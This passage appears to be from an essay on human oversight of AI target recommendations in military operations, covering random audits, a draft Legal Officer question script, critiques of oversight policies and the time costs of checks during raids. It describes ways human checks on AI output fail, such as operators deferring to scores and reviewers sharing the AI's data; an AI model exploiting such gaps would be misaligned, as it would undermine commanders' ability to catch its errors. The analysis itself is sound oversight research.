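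A unit also needs to audit approvals at random, because logs don't reveal mistakes that nobody noticed. Suppose it examines 50 out of 1,000. If 10 percent of all approvals are wrong, the sample will contain about five errors, and the chance that it contains none is about 0.5 percent. If 2 percent are wrong, the chance of finding none is about 36 percent, so a clean audit would be weak evidence that the error rate is below 2 percent. The auditors also need information that the original reviewers did not have, or they will repeat the same mistakes.

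If auditors reviewed only approvals, operators would learn that they could reject targets without scrutiny. Auditing a random sample of rejections as well would help correct this, although it is often harder to find out what a rejected target really was.

### Five questions in thirty seconds

In 2026, The Cove published five draft procedures for Australian units that receive targets from AI. One makes the operator read out the software's confidence score and the source of its data before the commander can authorise a strike. Others flag suspect data, require a second authority for riskier strikes and trigger a review afterwards. The fifth is a script of questions for the unit's Legal Officer. The author offers them as examples for units to develop, not as tested procedures.

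The article opens with a commander who receives a recommendation at 02:47. It comes from a model supplied by an ally and has a confidence level of 94 percent. The ally's analysts, whom the commander has never met, have spent 16 hours building a file on the target's habits. The commander has 90 seconds to decide, and the Legal Officer has 30 seconds to advise.

The Legal Officer first asks whether the unit can show that the target is lawful without relying on the AI. The ally's file might be enough, but not if the model's output was based on the same file. The officer then asks whether the expected civilian harm is still proportionate. That judgement can be no more reliable than the damage estimate, which may also come from software.

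The Legal Officer then asks where the data came from. In this case it came from a partner, so the target gets a flag. Under the draft, a flag changes the paperwork and the later review but doesn't stop the strike. The fourth question is whether Australian rules of engagement permit the attack, whatever standard the ally built into the tool. The last question is what the Legal Officer would ask if there were ten more seconds.

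Asking five questions in 30 seconds leaves six seconds for each, including the commander's acknowledgement. That is too little time to investigate anything, so the staff must find most of the answers beforehand. The script's main benefit may be showing them what to look for during the 16 hours.

The draft does not cover what happens if the Legal Officer answers "no" or "I don't know". A unit that adopts the script should add that answering "I don't know" to the question about lawfulness or the one about Australian rules means holding fire and calling a named officer. The unit should also act on the answer to the last question. If that answer is "How old is this image?" and the target is a building, the commander usually has ten seconds to find out.

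### Can oversight rules make things worse?

Ben Green studied 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he argues that people mostly can't provide the required oversight, and that the policies therefore legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can point to the human reviewer when somebody objects. He would instead make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, and show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the algorithm.

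His argument fits military targeting well. Officials answered worries about AI in the war with Iran by pointing to the humans who approve the strikes. His remedy is harder to apply there, since armies keep their systems secret. A parliamentary committee or an inspector general could perhaps examine the evidence in private.

Green's doubts about human reviewers do not apply to every task. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether court files met the requirements for a ruling against a defendant who had not responded. Reviewers with an AI assistant caught most of its mistakes but followed some, and good advice helped them more than bad advice hurt them. But these reviewers had requirements to check against, which an operator who sees only a label and a score may not have.

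Other sceptics think that no procedure can restore operators' judgment unless armies slow down or use the software for fewer tasks. The ICRC's *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions* notes that militaries already recognise "tactical patience" as a way to reduce civilian casualties. The ICRC wants operators to have time to deliberate and a separate source to check the software's output against. According to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence magazine, a thousand strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each decision, and questioning the software can use up the time it saves.

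The 86-second figure is based on one commander deciding on all the strikes, though several could share the work. The warning is still sound, because every measure added to the screen or the procedure takes time away from something else. The article proposes having a second AI challenge each recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds. This AI could find some mistakes quickly, but if it relied on the same database it would miss the same outdated entry, and a person would still have to judge its objections.

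### When added steps cost lives

During a fast attack, the same steps can lead to the deaths of the people they are meant to protect. In the hypothetical raid of 20 missiles, a five-second prompt to consider the evidence against each label would cut the interceptors the operator can approve from eight to five. Three more missiles would get through unless another defence stopped them.

Crews can greatly reduce the checking they have to do during a raid by testing the IFF, agreeing on routes for friendly aircraft and deciding which tracks the weapon may engage without approval before the raid begins. When the target is a building, most of the measures require little except labour. A unit could therefore use a short procedure for attacks in progress and a long one for everything else.

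The difficulty is deciding which cases are urgent. The hurry before the attack on Iran, for example, came from the attackers' own plan. A commander who wants the short procedure should have to record what would be lost by waiting.

### Practical wisdom

Even carefully written procedures won't fit every case an operator meets. Wood and Rebera argue that recognising an exception takes what Aristotle called practical wisdom, and not just another rule. Practical wisdom is the ability to see what matters in a particular situation, and people acquire it through experience and good character. In their view, a commander should not use a system whose workings nobody can inspect unless doing without it would exhaust the capacity for judgment that the commander will need for later decisions.

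Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two instructors at the US Army Command and General Staff College, worry that software will weaken officers' ability to deliberate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, they draw on Aristotle's claim that people become just by doing just acts. They argue that officers who regularly let software deliberate for them get less practice, even if its answers are better than theirs, and they call this moral deskilling. They recommend teaching staff work both with and without AI and training officers not to rely on it too much. They accept that routinely ignoring a useful tool would also be imprudent.

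This account of what Stanislav Petrov did is persuasive, but it is harder to put into practice in an army. Wood and Rebera want superiors to take decisions about these systems away from subordinates who lack the judgment to make them. Superiors must therefore know their subordinates well, which is difficult in teams as new as the AWACS crew over Iraq in 1994.

Commanders must also know their own limits, and tired people are often bad at noticing how tired they are. Wood and Rebera add that a commander who has delegated only what was necessary should end the day with almost no capacity for judgment left. This standard discourages needless delegation, but it leaves commanders with little capacity to handle an emergency late in the day. A fixed limit on shifts is a cruder measure but probably a safer one.

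Experience can also mislead operators. Crews in the Gulf had experience of challenging military aircraft, but it did not prepare them for an airliner. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, concluded in 2009 that it is trustworthy only if the environment is regular enough to learn from and people find out whether they were right.

Wood and Rebera present good character as a complement to rules and better technology. They say that many of the qualities they value can't be measured, which makes it hard for an army to know whether a course in practical wisdom has worked. But an army could test part of the claim by randomly assigning some officers to the course and others to the same number of hours practising with the software, then giving both groups an exercise with planted errors and a few cases that no rule covers.
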